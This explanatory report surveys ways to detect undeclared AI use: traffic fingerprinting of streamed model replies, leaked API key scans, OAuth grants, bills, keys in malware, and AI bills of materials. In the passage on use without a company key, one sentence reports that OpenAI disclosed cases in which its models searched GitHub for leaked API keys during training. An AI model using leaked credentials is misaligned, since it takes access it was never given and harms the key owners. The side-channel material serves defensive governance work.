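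Bursts carried most of the information about the model. A classifier that used only burst measurements reached 94.2%, while one that used only the total size of the reply reached 23.1%. However, the classifier may have learned differences in message format rather than in how each model writes. The smallest burst from the server was usually the same size for a given model, with eight different sizes across the ten models. A server that included the model's name in every message could produce that pattern, since the names have different lengths. Pouryousef and colleagues describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, so a change in the server's message format might change the fingerprint even if the model did not change.

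Recognition also became less accurate when conditions changed. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the prompts were worded differently, and to between 75.0% and 88.8% when the models ran with a different randomness setting. For multi-agent tasks, it fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier had been trained on traffic from teams that coordinated differently. With a longer list of 20 candidate models, the classifier still reached 92.2%. It could also identify a team's task from a single agent's traffic in 66.5% or 78.0% of cases, depending on how the team was organised.

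### Known models against everything else

Pouryousef and colleagues ran a closed-set test, in which every trace came from one of the ten models on the classifier's list. The classifier would have labelled even a recording of a video call as one of those models. An open-set test adds traces from outside the list and checks whether the classifier rejects them.

Zhang and colleagues ran an open-set test with 428 traces from 166 GPTs outside the original 50. The F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848. But the new traces also came from GPTs on the same website, so the test did not show how AgentPrint would handle a file download or a software update. In all four studies, the observer already knew something that a company searching for undeclared AI would have to discover.

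| Study | What the observer already knew | What the observer had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | The provider's addresses and protocol | The text and topic of the reply |
| McDonald and Bar Or | The provider and model | Whether the question was about money laundering |
| Zhang and colleagues | That the user was talking to a GPT | Which GPT it was |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | When each interaction began and ended | The model, prompt category or team task |

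Pouryousef and colleagues had the considerable advantage of a log showing when each interaction started and ended, which they used to divide their recordings. A company has no such log for software it does not know about. A laptop may be syncing files and receiving email while an agent makes several model calls at once, perhaps over a single connection. An observer would have to separate this traffic before measuring any of the patterns the classifier had learned.

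The models in the benchmark were also small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and Pouryousef and colleagues ran them on their own server. All the agents in the team experiments used the same 3-billion-parameter model. Commercial providers run larger models on hardware that many customers share, and send packets over the public internet. The shared hardware and the public internet probably both make timing less regular. Two studies, one by McDonald and Bar Or and the other by Zhang and colleagues, did test commercial services, so some of the signal probably survives, but neither measured how well it separates model traffic from other traffic.

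Testing whether packet sizes and timing can identify model traffic on an ordinary network would require a large and varied sample of ordinary connections, including some that resemble a streamed reply. Internet phone calls, for example, commonly send a small packet every 20 milliseconds, and typical gaps for the ten models in the benchmark ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds. A phone call would be fairly easy to rule out because it sends similar amounts in both directions. A server log sent to an administrator line by line or a feed of share prices would be harder to rule out. The false-positive rate would have to be very low, since almost all connections on an ordinary network have nothing to do with AI.

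### Tools that score traffic shape

A few open-source tools try to recognise model traffic this way. Knostic's *AgentSonar* runs on a computer, links each outgoing connection to a process and a domain, and gives each pair a score from 0 to 1. Its built-in rules look for small packets, long-lived or streaming connections, an imbalance between traffic sent and received, and signs that a program other than a browser opened the connection. It does not come with a list of AI domains.

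Knostic's documentation includes an example that scores 0.8. In ten seconds, a program sends 1,000 bytes in 10 packets and receives 50,000 bytes in 300 packets. The incoming packets average 167 bytes and arrive about every 33 milliseconds, much as a streamed reply would. A program that displays live share prices could produce the same numbers. An agent may send a long conversation and get back one short command, which reverses the imbalance.

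Knostic gives no detection or false-alarm rates for AgentSonar. The user makes the final decision, reviewing high-scoring pairs and marking each as an agent or as noise. The tool also records the domain and, where it can, the process, so it is not a pure test of traffic shape. It can analyse traffic copied from other machines, but then it usually cannot identify the process.

*AgentSniff*, another open-source scanner, relies more on names. It combines seven methods and rates its monitoring of DNS lookups for model providers as "High" confidence, although this is not a measured rate.

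Traffic shape could still help an analyst review domains missing from a catalog. The analyst could start with those whose traffic looks most like a streamed reply, and might find an unlisted relay sooner. False alarms would take some of the analyst's time but would not block anyone's access to a site. A low score would not rule out model traffic to a domain, because a program that does not stream its replies would also score low.

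### Privacy and padding

An employer that records packet sizes to find undeclared AI also collects the kind of data from which McDonald and Bar Or inferred conversation topics. Microsoft's announcement of their work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), presents the attack as a threat to the privacy of personal and business conversations with chatbots. Anyone who later obtains the recordings could run such an attack, even if the employer never does.

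The choice of agent can reveal something about the user even if the topic stays hidden. Zhang and colleagues estimated the occupational groups of 49 people from their rankings of the GPTs they would use at work. The correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. This figure is an estimate of the risk, because they simulated the errors that traffic analysis would introduce and did not record these people's traffic.

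Canale and Soulis decided against traffic analysis partly because, they write, inferring topics "comes uncomfortably close to the content that a governance tool should not look at". They also had practical objections. Someone must place a sensor on the network path and train a model for each agent and provider, and the result is only a probability, without identifying the process or user. A company could reduce the privacy risk by keeping only a score for each connection and deleting the packet measurements, but it would then have less evidence for investigating an alarm.

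Providers have an interest in making these attacks harder. After Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length attack, Cloudflare added a field of random length to each message that its Workers AI service streams. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes a similar field that is on by default. Customers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth, so the same model may produce two different patterns of packet sizes. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI and xAI dealt with their attack in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

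Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than to protect privacy. McDonald and Bar Or estimated about 4 tokens per message for Alibaba's Qwen models, 6 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 55 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Grouping did not reliably protect users, since the Qwen models were among the 17 for which the projected precision was 100%.

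Padding also left much of the signal in place. When McDonald and Bar Or tested it on GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud, the classifier's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. They judged that the attack was probably no longer practical at that level, though better methods could change this. Padding hides the length of each token but leaves the reply's pace and its total size over several seconds partly visible. Zhang and colleagues, whose method uses totals over time slices, say major providers had already adopted grouping and padding.

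None of these tests measured how padding affects a company's ability to find model traffic among other traffic. Random padding probably hinders topic recognition more than detection of model traffic, because topic recognition depends heavily on exact packet sizes, whereas a steady series of small packets still looks like a stream when their sizes vary. Stronger protection would hinder both. McDonald and Bar Or also tried inserting dummy packets at random intervals, which typically doubled or tripled the amount of traffic, and they mention sending packets of equal size at a constant rate as a stronger defence with high overhead. If providers adopted a constant rate to protect their users from eavesdroppers, a company's own sensors could no longer detect the reply's timing pattern either.

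## API keys, permissions and bills as evidence of use

Most programs that call a model send an API key with every request so that the provider knows which account to bill. Packet sizes and timing do not show the account. Copies of the key may sit in code, chat messages and configuration files, and the provider keeps a record of the key's use. An organisation can often search for the copies and check the record long after a script has stopped running, whichever network the computer was on.

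### What a key shows

An account holder requests an API key on the provider's website. The provider generates a long random string as the key, usually displays it only once, and stores enough information to recognise it later. The account holder copies the key into a program, which sends it with each call. The provider looks up the account, checks that it may use the requested model, and charges the account for the call. Anyone who obtains the key can make calls on that account, because the provider checks only the key.

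An API key in a file suggests that someone created it, but doesn't show that anyone used it. Many developers create a key to try out a service and then forget about it. An entry in the provider's log shows that someone used the key. If several programs share the key, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a process log, to tell which one made the calls.

The name attached to a key also may not identify the person using it. *GitHub Upgrades Secret Scanning with Enterprise-Wide Metadata Controls* (Moen, 2026) reports that GitHub can now show the owner's name and email address when it finds a leaked OpenAI key, but the owner may be a team leader who created the key for six developers to share.

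### Searching for keys and testing them

Many providers build a recognisable pattern into their keys. OpenAI's keys contain the characters T3BlbkFJ, which is "OpenAI" in Base64, a way of encoding data as text. A scanner can search for such patterns in every file, including old versions in a repository's history, where a deleted key often survives. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) distinguishes this method from AI detection, in which a model reads the surrounding code to find passwords and other secrets that have no predictable format.

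A key's format may not be enough to tell whether it gives access to an AI model. A key for Gemini, Google's AI model, starts with the same characters as a Google Maps key, which developers are supposed to put in public web pages. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon describes a scan of millions of websites that found nearly 3,000 keys that had been deployed for services such as Maps but also gave access to Gemini. Willison (2026) explains that a developer can publish a harmless Maps key that later gains this access when the Gemini API is switched on. Such a key can be used for model calls even if nobody has ever made one with it.

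Scanning code alone misses many keys. In 2025, 28% of the leaks that the security company GitGuardian recorded inside organisations appeared only outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff paste keys while fixing urgent problems. Build logs can also contain keys if a build script prints its settings. Keys may also enter a program after the developer has written it. *Keys on Doormats* (Durumeric, 2026) examined 10 million websites and found 1,748 exposed credentials for 14 providers, including cloud and payment services. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the compiled files served by the websites, so a scan of the source code would probably have missed them.

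The next step is usually to check whether a key is live. The scanner sends the provider one harmless request, such as asking for the account's name, and reads the response code. A success means the key works, a rejection means it is invalid or revoked, and a rate-limit error is inconclusive. GitHub used this method on its own repositories after a scan raised more than 20,000 alerts for secrets of all kinds. Five repositories accounted for about 18,000 of the alerts, and every secret in them was inactive, mostly because GitHub tests its scanner on realistic fakes. Clearing the rest took most of nine months, partly because someone had to find out who owned each working credential. GitHub also involved its lawyers, since testing a key may mean using someone else's credential.

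Automatic checks of whether an API key still works now cover more AI services. *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* reports that GitHub added one for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek in March 2026. But these checks only show whether a stranger could use a stolen key today. A company looking for undeclared AI should also keep keys that no longer work, because a key revoked last week may have been used for thousands of calls before that. The check may also appear in the provider's log as a use of the key, so investigators should save the log before running it.

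### How many AI keys leak

The largest recent count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells scanning tools, monitors new commits (saved changes to code) in public GitHub repositories. In 2025 it detected 28.65 million new secrets, of which 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. About 113,000 of the AI-service secrets were DeepSeek keys.

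GitHub's growth explains some of the increase. Public commits rose by 43%, so AI secrets per commit rose by about 27%. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services during the year, which could raise the count even if developers were no more careless. The total is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the same study. Detectors for specific services found 55.4% of all secrets, and AI services accounted for 3.4% of those, or about 540,000. The larger total may include secrets that GitGuardian's classifier attributed to AI without recognising the provider.

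The sample covers only public GitHub, so it includes students' projects but not companies' private code. Private code probably contains secrets more often, since 32.2% of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored contained at least one, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Counts of secrets also depend heavily on the method. GitHub reported more than 39 million leaked secrets of all kinds in 2024, nearly twice the 21 million that GitGuardian's growth rate implies for that year.

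GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, of which 2,117 still worked. Many of the working secrets were for databases, search services or design tools rather than for models. An MCP configuration file is evidence that someone set up tools for an agent, even if it contains no key for a model provider.

A leaked key gives little indication of when anyone used it, because keys can work for years. Truffle Security tested credentials of all kinds from a snapshot of 224 million public repositories taken in August 2025 (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). In July 2026, 543,699 of them still worked, and half of those had been public for at least 784 days.

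### Comparing keys issued, used and found

Large providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let administrators list their organisation's keys and see how much each one has been used. Suppose a company has one account with a provider. The console lists 40 keys, and the usage log shows calls made with 28 of them in the past month. A scan of the company's code and chat messages finds 19 different strings in the provider's key format. The security team matches these strings to the listed keys using the few characters of each key that the console displays.

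| On the company's account | Used in the past month | Found by the scan | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 18 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 8 |
| No | Unknown | Yes | 5 |

The file where the scan found each of the ten keys in the first row suggests which program uses that key, but a copy of the key elsewhere could have made the calls. GitGuardian examined secrets that an attack on JavaScript packages had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

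The 18 keys that were used but not found are probably on laptops, in server settings or in a secrets manager, a program that stores keys outside the code. The team would have to ask the people who created them where they are. It can revoke the 12 unused keys with little risk, although a report that runs once a quarter might stop working. The last five strings could be employees' personal keys, a supplier's keys, old keys that the console no longer lists, or made-up examples from documentation. The company cannot look up usage for these five, because the provider shows it only to the account holder.

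To tell how much of the use is undeclared, the team needs the company's register of approved AI applications as well as these numbers. If the register accounts for 22 of the 28 keys in use, the other six are undeclared use, even if nobody would have objected to it. This comparison would miss a script that uses a key registered to another program, unless the script caused a jump in the key's usage or made calls when the approved program was not running.

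### Permissions granted through OAuth

An API key lets a company's program reach a model. OAuth, a standard for granting one service limited access to another, often lets an AI application reach the company's data. When an employee connects an AI meeting assistant to a work calendar, the assistant sends the employee to Google's or Microsoft's sign-in page. The page lists the permissions the assistant is requesting, such as reading calendar entries or sending email. If the employee agrees, Google or Microsoft issues the assistant a token, which it presents with each request for data.

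Administrators can usually list the access granted to each application, including the user and the permissions involved. Reviewing this list can reveal AI services that run entirely on a supplier's servers and leave almost no trace on the user's laptop. The permissions also show how much damage an application could do, which a network log cannot show. An application with permission to read every file in a shared drive deserves attention even if it has sent very little traffic.

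A grant shows that someone gave an application permission, but the application may not have used it. Many grants stay in place long after the employee has stopped using the service, so the reviewer needs an activity log to see whether the application has recently opened any data. The list of grants also does not show which applications contain a model. A reviewer may recognise a well-known chatbot, but a scheduling tool that added a model last month has the same name and permissions as before. If an employee pastes a document into a chatbot, that use does not appear in the list because pasting requires no grant.

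### Bills and expense claims

A finance department sometimes has evidence that the security team lacks. An expense claim can reveal a chatbot subscription, and a cloud bill may have a separate line for a service such as Amazon Bedrock. These records show who paid and roughly how much the account used, but rarely which program made the calls. They often arrive weeks after the calls.

Small uses are easy to overlook on a bill. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a script that makes 50 calls of 1,000 tokens each working day costs about $1 a month. Free tools produce no bill, and a model inside a product the company already pays for may not appear as a separate charge.

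Even heavy use can go unnoticed if nobody expects an invoice. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody realised for weeks. METR was not paying for the tokens, which probably removed the most obvious warning. A spending limit or an alert on each key's daily usage would not have depended on an invoice.

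### Keys and prompts inside malware

A program that calls a commercial model directly needs a key, and many developers put the key in the program itself. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, describes a 2025 attempt to find malware by searching for these keys. The group wrote search rules for the key formats of major providers and ran them over a year of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files for analysis.

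The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all of the files were harmless, and about half were Android apps. Their developers had probably been careless or had not realised that others could extract the keys. To narrow the list, SentinelLABS started with the files that contained the most keys, since known malware often carried several in case a provider blocked one. Samples of PromptSteal, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the hacking group APT28, contained 284 different keys for the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

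One result was MalTerminal, a Windows program that prompts GPT-4 to write ransomware or remote-control code while the program runs. It used an interface that OpenAI deprecated in November 2023, so it may be the oldest known malware of this kind. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had deployed it.

Prompts were also evidence of model use, because a program usually contains the instructions it sends to the model. SentinelLABS extracted prompts from files, had a language model score them for malicious intent, and read the highest-scoring ones. Prompts were better than keys for judging a program's purpose, because they describe what the developer wanted the model to do.

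An embedded key has very low precision as a test for malware, because most files that contain one are harmless. It is more useful to a company that wants to know whether a program it has bought calls a model, because most of those harmless files would count as leads. The key still does not prove that the program makes calls, and SentinelLABS could not measure recall because nobody knows how many such programs VirusTotal holds. PolySwarm's *Rise of the AI-Enabled Malware* reports that the malware PROMPTFLUX contains Gemini keys, but a search for their format would also match apps that only display a map, because Google uses the same format for Maps keys.

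The AI provider may have better evidence than anyone who examines the malware file. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that malware's requests to AI providers probably created logs that those providers could investigate. A provider can also revoke the API key, which may stop every copy of the malware that depends on it.

### Use without a company key

When an employee uses a personal account with a model provider, the API key does not appear in the company's console and the charges go to a private card. The company may find the key if the employee saves it in company code. Otherwise, it has to look for evidence on the network or the employee's laptop.

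When a program uses a stolen key, its calls appear in the log and on the bill of the organisation that owns the key, not the one where the program runs. Keys can leak from services that store them for customers. *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a breach of the coding agent OpenCode's Console service that may have exposed users' keys. AI models can also use leaked keys themselves, and *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases in which its own models did so.

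Some programs on cloud servers have no permanent key. Instead, they prove their identity to the cloud platform and receive a credential that expires, often within an hour. GitGuardian recommends this because a leaked credential soon becomes useless, but it also means a scanner has no key to find in the code. The cloud platform's audit log can still identify the program, because it records which identity made each request, but only if the company has given each program or agent its own identity. Programs that share an identity are as hard to distinguish in the log as programs that share a key.

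An employee who uses a chatbot in a browser signs in with a password or a company login, and the browser stores a session cookie, a temporary string that keeps the employee signed in. There is no API key for a scanner to find. The company's sign-in records show when a session began if the employee used the company login, but they don't include what the employee typed, and they don't cover personal logins.

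A local model leaves no provider log or bill and normally needs no API key, so a key scan will miss it.

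## Bills of materials for software and AI

A supplier knows more about its product than a customer can learn from network traffic or API keys. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, usually written by the supplier. An AI-BOM extends the list to models, datasets and other AI components. With an accurate list, a customer could find out before installing a product that it uses a model.

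### What an SBOM records and how it is made

An SBOM lists each component's name, version, producer and an identifier that also works in other databases. It records which components depend on which. If an accounting program uses a web framework that uses a logging library, the library is a transitive dependency of the program. Companies easily overlook transitive dependencies. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 that more than 10 million software projects contained through a hidden dependency.

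Even an ordinary SBOM can point to undeclared AI. If it lists a model provider's client library, the product can probably call that provider. But a developer can also call a model with a general-purpose web library, and then nothing in the SBOM suggests AI.

Most SBOM authors use software tools to generate the lists. Before a program is built, a tool can read the source code and the files in which developers declare the packages they use. During the build, it can record the packages that actually go into the program. Afterwards, it can compare pieces of the finished program with known libraries. These methods can produce different lists, because developers declare some packages they never use and copy in other code without declaring it. Authors should therefore state the stage at which they generated the list, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026),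 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations.

SBOM tools often miss components. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili cite a test of seven tools on 50 Rust projects, in which the tools consistently listed fewer components than Rust's package manager recorded. They also cite a study of 186 GitHub projects in which only 7% of the SBOM files contained every field in the US government's 2021 baseline. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that different tools often produce different lists from the same input.

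### What an AI-BOM adds

Two products with identical packages can behave very differently if they use different models. An AI-BOM therefore has fields for the model's name, version and producer, any model it derives from, its training data, its licence and its known limitations. It may also contain a hash of the model file, a short code computed from the file's contents. A customer who has the file can recompute the hash, and a different result means the file has changed.

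A supplier that calls a hosted model has no model file to hash, and the provider may update the model without changing its name. The supplier can name the provider and the service, but often cannot tell which version of the model it is using.

The two widely used formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which the software security foundation OWASP started. Ecma International published CycloneDX 1.7 as a formal standard, the *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

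| | SPDX 3.0 AI profile | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for a model | An "AI package" linked to other entries | A component of the type "machine-learning-model", with an optional model card |
| Required for each model | Supplier, version, purpose, release time, download location, two licence links | Type and name |
| Entry for an outside API | No dedicated profile | A "service" |
| Entry for an agent | A field for whether the system acts autonomously | No dedicated type |
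| Missing information | "No assertion" | Lists marked complete, incomplete or unknown |

The licence rule comes from SPDX's *AI*, the profile's official page. One link gives the licence the producer declares, and the other gives the licence the SBOM's author concludes is correct. The remaining required fields come from nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a third-party description that may be based on a draft of the standard. A download location is required, but a hosted model doesn't have one.

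SPDX is adding missing support for hosted models and agents. In January, SPDX (2026) released a test version of SPDX 3.1 that covers services. According to Bennet's *What is new in SPDX 3.1*, the AI profile also gains entries for AI agents, prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to a prompt.

CycloneDX can already describe a call to a hosted model as a service, its term for an external API that the software may call. The entry can include the service's address, authentication requirements and data flow. But CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* illustrates model entries with downloadable models such as Alibaba's Qwen-7B, so a supplier that follows its examples may not think to list an API.

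Here is an invented CycloneDX record for a product that sends invoices to a hosted model.

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "application", "bom-ref": "invoice-reader",
    "name": "Invoice Reader", "version": "4.2.0" } },
  "components": [ {
    "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "model",
    "name": "example-large", "version": "unknown" } ],
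  "services": [ {
    "bom-ref": "model-api", "name": "Text generation API",
    "provider": { "name": "Example Model Provider" },
    "endpoints": [ "api.model-provider.example" ],
    "authenticated": true,
    "data": [ { "flow": "bi-directional",
                "classification": "customer invoices" } ] } ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "invoice-reader", "dependsOn": [ "model-api" ] },
    { "ref": "model-api", "dependsOn": [ "model" ] } ],
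  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "complete", "dependencies": [ "invoice-reader" ] },
    { "aggregate": "unknown", "dependencies": [ "model-api" ] } ]
}
```

A customer can learn from this record that invoices leave the product, who receives them and which host name to look for in a proxy log. In the last lines, the supplier states that it has listed all of Invoice Reader's direct dependencies but does not know what else the model provider uses. The record does not show whether Invoice Reader is an agent. To show this, the supplier would need to state whether the program acts on the model's replies and has tools for doing so.

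### The 2026 minimum elements

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary minimum elements for an AI-BOM. The 50 elements are grouped into seven clusters: 10 describe the AI-BOM itself, 9 the system as a whole, 13 its models, 10 its datasets, 2 its infrastructure, 4 its security and 2 its performance. They add to the general minimum elements for all software, which CISA and its partners updated on 29 July.

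TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the general SBOM update expanded the data fields from seven to 17 and created no new legal requirement. In the update, CISA also asks for all components, including transitive dependencies, whereas the 2021 baseline asked only for top-level ones.

Neither the G7 nor the CISA guidance clearly requires a producer to list a call to an outside model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group mentions the APIs of external services only as an example of what a producer might include under "System data flow", though its models cluster covers the models "used by the AI system", which would naturally include a hosted one. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. A hosted model fits that definition but not the explanation that follows, which describes one component including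 another. CISA leaves any extra elements for cloud services and AI to later work.

The G7 and CISA elements include little about agents. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists agents among the possible parts of an AI system and gives agent communication protocols as an example under data flow. It considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it, noting that countries may address autonomy in other ways, including safety requirements. CISA has no separate element for agents. A producer could therefore fill in every element in both sets without stating plainly that its product can run commands on a customer's computer.

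CISA has the stricter rule for missing information. If a required field is empty, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld, and customers may treat the SBOM as incomplete if essential data is withheld. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks authors to mark a missing version or hash as unknown, but has no general rule about withholding. Both rules work only for components that the author knows about.

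### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM for most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main obligations apply, manufacturers must draw up the SBOM in a common machine-readable format and include it in the product's technical documentation. A separate duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026.

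The Act requires the SBOM to cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA asks for. A manufacturer could therefore leave out a model provider's library that another package brings in. Market surveillance authorities can request the SBOM, but manufacturers do not have to publish it or give it to customers. The Act also has no separate SBOM rule for AI models, so a company that wants to know about model calls will probably have to ask for that information in its contract.

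### How complete AI-BOMs are

The largest measurement covers models on Hugging Face. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records for 2,942,466 models and kept 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran an open-source OWASP generator, which builds a CycloneDX record from each model's public page and scores it out of 100. The score for each category is

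category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

The generator adds up the category scores and deducts 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, 20% if four or more are missing, and a further 5% if at least five important fields are missing.

| Category | Weight | Average share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 82% |
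| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External references | 10 | 68% |

The average total was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7. The averages add up to about 57 before deductions, so most records probably lost 5%.

Of the 97,940 records, 73% gave a licence, 39% a dataset, 17% technical limitations and 10% a safety assessment. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

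Some of these gaps probably come from the generator. No record had an entry for intended use, although many model cards on Hugging Face have a section about it. The metadata score was 40% for nearly every model because the generator almost always filled in the same two of the five fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. The figures therefore measure what this tool could extract, and publishers may have documented more.

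The study scored how completely each record's fields were filled in for one known model, but finding undeclared AI depends on whether the list includes every model. A supplier could score 100 for one model and leave another off the list. The sample contains no commercial products or API-only models, so the study did not measure how often suppliers omit model calls.

### Generators and signed claims

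Better tools for generating bills of materials can reduce accidental gaps in them. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces SPDX 3.0 records from the systems developers already use. It takes facts such as training settings from MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments, and can also read GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face. If a fact is missing from one source, the tool tries the next. A language model writes the descriptive fields from the project's code and documentation.

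Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects after adding MLflow to each project's training scripts. They rated 59% of the 124 generated fields as perfect and 32% as good, with only minor details missing. Fields copied from MLflow and Kaggle were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented details or lost track of context, and it did poorly on limitations that nobody had written down. AIGen can list a model only if it appears in one of the sources, so it would miss a model that a developer never logged or mentioned.

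Another problem is that someone may alter a component or its record. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting such changes with a chain of signed statements that follows a model from training to use. The chain begins with signed hashes of the training data and code. After training, another signed statement links these to the model's weights, the numbers it learned. A final statement links the weights and settings to the software that runs the model. Anyone with the files can recompute the hashes and check the signatures, and the check fails if someone has replaced a dataset or altered the weights.

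Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with existing formats in four use cases but do not report a measured test. They note that "trusted" here depends on assumptions, including that the dataset providers and signers are trustworthy. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but a supplier can still sign an incomplete list. With a hosted model, only the provider has the weights, so a customer can check the provider's signature but can't recompute the hash.

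### Can a declaration reveal what its author omits?

A sceptic could argue that these lists are useless for finding undeclared AI, because an undeclared component is by definition missing from them. The argument has three premises:

1. A supplier can leave a component out, by mistake or on purpose.
2. A list with a component missing looks the same as a complete list.
3. The customer has no other way to learn what the product contains.

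If all three are true, the customer can't discover the omission.

Suppliers may leave components out of a bill of materials to conceal them, but omissions can have other causes. Suppliers' tools miss packages, and their own suppliers may not tell them everything. A supplier may also decide in good faith that a remote API is not a component, since the 2026 guidance can be read that way.

An incomplete list often looks complete. If the supplier of Invoice Reader deleted the model, the service and every reference to them, the record would still be valid CycloneDX and could still include the supplier's claim that its list of dependencies is complete. But customers can spot some omissions. A list may include a model provider's client library but no model service, or the supplier may advertise an AI assistant that appears nowhere in the list. An author who follows CISA's rule also has to mark withheld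 information, so the customer can ask about it.

The argument's weakest premise is that customers have no other source of information. This is false for software that runs on their own machines, because they can examine the files and watch the traffic. The argument does show that a list cannot prove its own completeness. This matters because CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the flawed component. By the same reasoning, a customer would treat a list without an AI model as evidence that the product does not use one, but that evidence is only as good as the supplier's search for components.

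Customers can test a bill of materials by comparing it with what is observed. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili describe JBomAudit, which compares a Java program's SBOM with its compiled code. They also describe a tool that runs software in an isolated environment and looks for components that its package files do not declare. Scanners that infer components from source code allow a similar comparison, and an inspector could compare a datacentre's declaration with measurements of its power use. CycloneDX 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, is designed to record both what an agent may do and what it has been observed doing.

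A mismatch between the list and network logs is stronger evidence than a match. If Invoice Reader's list contained no outside services but a proxy log showed the product contacting a model provider, the customer would know the list was wrong or out of date. If the log showed no such connection, the product might still have a feature that calls a model but wasn't used that month.

Signed build records also make omission harder. They show how a program was built, by whom and from what inputs. SLSA, a framework that Google introduced in 2021, has levels from 0, with no build record, to 3, with a hardened build system that resists tampering. At the higher levels, a developer cannot easily remove a package from the record after using it. But a program calls a model when it runs, and the provider's address may be in a setting that the customer or supplier changes later. A build record might therefore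 include a client library but not the model service that the program eventually calls.

Legal liability can discourage false statements even when customers can't check them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That rule does not cover what a supplier tells its customers, so customers depend mainly on contract law. A supplier that leaves an optional field blank may not have made a false statement. A customer can therefore ask directly whether the product, or any service behind it, sends data to an AI model, and require the supplier to announce changes. A written "no" is better evidence than a missing entry because the supplier has more to lose if it is false, although the deterrent is weak if the supplier expects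 that nobody will find out.

### Models on a supplier's servers

Customers have the least evidence of a model call when a supplier makes it from its own servers, because nothing changes on the customers' laptops or networks. Suppose a company's staff enter complaints into an online helpdesk, and the helpdesk's supplier starts sending each complaint to a hosted model that suggests how urgent it is. The supplier holds the API key and receives the bill.

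If the supplier runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, there is no model provider to contact either. The company might notice a new feature, such as a chat window, but would be much less likely to notice a model that sorts complaints overnight.

Bills of materials for online services could close some of this gap. In CycloneDX, such a list describes the services, their addresses, the kinds of data they handle and the direction it moves. According to Ecma International's *Overview*, the software components behind each service are optional. The helpdesk supplier could therefore list a "ticket service" without mentioning the model it uses. CISA adds that online services change so often that a new SBOM for every change may overwhelm both supplier and customer. It mentions snapshots delivered through an API as one way to keep up. A customer who receives a list only once a quarter could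 go almost three months without learning of a new model call.

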